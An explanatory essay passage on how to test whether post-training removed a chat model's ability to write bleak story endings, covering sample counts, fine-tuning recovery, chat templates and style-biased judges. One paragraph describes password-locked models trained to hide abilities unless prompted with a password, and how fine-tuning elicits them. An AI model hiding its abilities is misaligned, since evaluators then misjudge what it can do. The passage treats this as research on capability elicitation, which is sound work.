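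The researcher then writes 100 new story openings and has each model continue each opening once. With no instruction about the ending, the base model writes 40 acceptable stories with bleak endings and the chat model writes 2. The 95% confidence intervals are roughly 30 to 50% for the base model and 0.2 to 7% for the chat model, so the default has clearly changed. If the base model had also written only 2, the novelist might be right about the chat model but wrong to blame post-training.

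Next, the researcher asks the chat model for endings without consolation. If 70 in 100 stories now end bleakly, and readers rate them as highly as the base model's bleak stories, post-training changed the presentation and the testing can stop. This result doesn't show that the chat model is better at bleak endings than the base model, because the researcher didn't ask the base model for them. If 70 stories end bleakly but only 10 of those pass the quality bar, the chat model can still follow the instruction but may have lost some of the skill, which the later steps would have to test.

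Suppose instead that the chat model writes only 5 acceptable bleak stories in 100 when asked. It hasn't completely lost the ability, but the researcher still doesn't know why asking so rarely works. The researcher can add a few bleak stories to the prompt as examples, on subjects unrelated to the openings so that copying is easy to spot. If the count rises to 60, the model can still write bleak endings, but they have become harder to elicit.

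Drawing more samples is most useful when the count is zero. If none of $n$ independent samples succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about $3/n$. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true rate as high as 3%, and zero in 1,000 with one as high as 0.3%. An automatic judge's mistakes matter more in large samples. A judge that wrongly labels 1% of stories as bleak would flag about ten of 1,000 stories from a model that never writes bleak ones, so people need to read every apparent success.

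A recognition test, in which the model picks the bleaker of two endings, can help show whether it understands the request, but passing the test doesn't mean the model could write such an ending.

### Recovery or new learning

If the count stays near 5 in 100 whatever the prompt, the researcher can fine-tune a copy of the chat model on, say, 50 bleak stories and repeat the test. If the count rises to 75 in 100, post-training had probably made the ability harder to access, unless the 50 stories taught the model that ability from scratch.

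The control from the relearning experiments can separate these explanations. Ideally, the comparison model would have the same size and post-training as the chat model, and the same pretraining text with the stories that end badly removed. If it writes only 15 bleak stories after the same fine-tuning, the chat model must have kept something useful. If it also writes 75, the chat model's recovery is no evidence that anything survived. Without such a model, the researcher can instead give the base model the same fine-tuning.

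Two models can also reach the same count at very different speeds. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much information a model absorbs from its training examples. They record the model's loss on each example just before training on it, $\ell_i$, and subtract the finished model's average loss on unseen examples, $L$:

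$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Suppose the loss on a bleak ending starts at 900 bits in both models and falls steadily to 800. If the chat model reaches 800 after 5 stories and the comparison model after 50, their losses above 800 add up to about 250 and 2,500 bits, so the comparison model had ten times as much to learn. Both models need the same training settings because the result depends on them. The paper supports the measure with proofs and simplified models, and leaves the experiments to a companion paper.

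Donoway and colleagues also explain why a few examples can have a large effect on a model that already has an ability. A model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer the task requires.

Early gains can also come from learning the format. A chat model that adds a comforting note after each story might improve because the 50 training stories taught it to stop when the story ends. The researcher can check this by fine-tuning another copy on 50 stories of the same length and format but with hopeful endings. If that copy also writes bleak stories more often when asked, part of the original gain came from learning the format.

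The researcher can also check whether the fine-tuning is able to bring out a hidden ability at all. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) trained models to hide some of their abilities unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring out an ability fully without the password, and could even bring out other abilities locked with different passwords. The researcher could lock bleak endings in a model that writes them well, then see whether fine-tuning on the 50 stories unlocks them. If it doesn't, the same method's failure on the chat model would be weak evidence of loss. If it does, the result would be less conclusive, because an ability that someone has hidden deliberately may be easier to recover than one that ordinary post-training has altered.

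### Templates, settings and familiar texts

The difference between 40 bleak stories and 2 may reflect the prompt as well as the training. Chat models normally receive requests in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks the user's and the assistant's turns, while base models usually receive plain text.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five chat models the same tasks with and without the chat template. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons, including all 15 involving stories. On one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the embedding distance between Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. Raising the temperature increased variety less with the template than without it. For a smaller Llama model, asking for creativity inside the template closed only 9 to 18% of the gap on the story tasks. The weights were the same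 with and without the template, so none of this difference comes from a loss of ability.

The bare prompt isn't a neutral measure of the model either. Yun and colleagues found that without the template it was trained on, one model's accuracy on GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 39% to 24% and its answers to general questions won fewer comparisons, though its accuracy on HumanEval programming problems rose from 16% to 30%. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from giving the model an unfamiliar kind of prompt. When they trained the same model without any template, its answers to bare prompts were much more varied than templated answers on one story task, but only slightly more varied on the other two.

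Testers can measure the chat template's effect by running both models on the same openings with and without it. If the chat model writes 2 bleak endings with the template and 30 without it, the template accounts for most of the change in the default. The base model may also need more than a bare request for a story, which it might continue with a list of further requests. A title and an opening paragraph, or a few complete stories, give it something to continue, and the chat model should get the same prompt.

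Using the same sampling temperature for both models can favour one of them. The researcher can try several temperatures on a separate set of openings, choose the best for each model, and also report results at a shared temperature. Length matters too, because a 200-word story has little room for a reversal of fortune, and a story that hits the output limit may have no ending. The researcher should give both models the same target length and enough space to finish, and report how many stories the models left incomplete. Karouzos and colleagues included summaries in their study partly because a summary's limited length reduces this problem.

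Familiar test material can make a model look more capable than it is. Given the opening of a famous tragedy, a model might reproduce the ending from memory, so the researcher in the example writes new openings. Karouzos and colleagues checked existing tests for runs of 13 consecutive words or tokens that also appeared in the post-training data. Nine of their 15 test sets had an overlap of 2% or less, and the other six had 7 to 30%. The results on those six followed the same pattern as on the rest. The check did not cover pretraining data, where overlap could help both the base model and the chat model.

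### Judges who reward style

Quality ratings are hard to get right because judges often respond to style. Zhang and colleagues report in *From Lists to Emojis* that preference models favour longer answers even when their quality is equal or lower. Feuer et al. (2025) found in *Style Outweighs Substance* that language-model judges put style ahead of factual accuracy and safety. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. In the same study, scoring each quality separately made language-model judges more reliable, especially on factual accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' ratings.

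Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, uses a statistical correction. It ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, the same one that turns raters' choices into rewards in RLHF. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds differences in style to that formula:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(s_A - s_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here $s$ is a model's strength, and $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability. Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on the votes. The features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The difference in length is divided by the combined length of the two answers and then rescaled. Before rescaling, a 20-token difference is 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

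A logistic regression on the votes estimates the models' strengths and the effects of style together, so a model that wins mainly by writing longer answers gets less credit for its wins. Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for each kind of formatting. With all four features included, Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th place. It rose to 14th with length alone and to 8th with formatting alone, so the correction depends on which features the analyst includes.

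The researcher could show readers pairs of stories, one from each model, and run the same regression on their choices. LMSYS cautions that its analysis is observational. A longer story might be better because it develops its characters more fully, so correcting for length could remove a real advantage. Asking both models for stories of the same length partly avoids this problem.

Tone could also affect judgements of bleak stories. Arena's *Sentiment Control* extends the regression to emoji and emotional tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the correction, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking. Meta had customised it to appeal to human raters, according to an Arena statement quoted in Willison (2025). The tone labels describe a chatbot's manner rather than the subject it writes about, so they don't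 show that voters dislike sad stories. Comparing the chat model's bleak stories with the base model's is still safer, because a dislike of bleakness would then affect both.

The order of the answers can also affect which one readers choose. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters tended to favour the answer on the left in a type of comparison that the site began testing in March 2026, and the site added a variable to correct for this. In the story test, the researcher can show each pair in both orders to different readers, much as Dierking and colleagues did with the answer options in their steering tests. Style also affects votes differently when the answers come from web searches, according to the changelog, so the researcher should estimate the effects of style from votes on stories rather than from votes on general chat.

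### Why failure never proves absence

A model that fails every step may still have the ability. A model can write a bleak ending if any prompt produces one, and an experiment can try only some prompts. For example, someone testing a password-locked model without the password could ask, add examples and draw many samples, and still wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Donoway and colleagues likewise note that a latent ability can be indistinguishable from an absent one if we look only at what a model does.

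Fine-tuning is a stronger test, but Greenblatt and Roger warn that it may be unreliable without good demonstrations, for example when a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people demonstrating it. Bleak stories are easy to find, but a voice that only the base model had would be harder to demonstrate, and the researcher might have to use the base model's own best stories as demonstrations.

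A failed search can still support a limited conclusion. Suppose the chat model writes no acceptable bleak endings in 1,000 attempts with the best known prompt and, when fine-tuned, learns to write them no faster than the comparison model. The researcher can report that the success rate with that prompt is probably below 0.3% and that there was no sign of a surviving ability during fine-tuning. This would justify calling the ability lost for practical purposes, though a better prompt could still prove that wrong.
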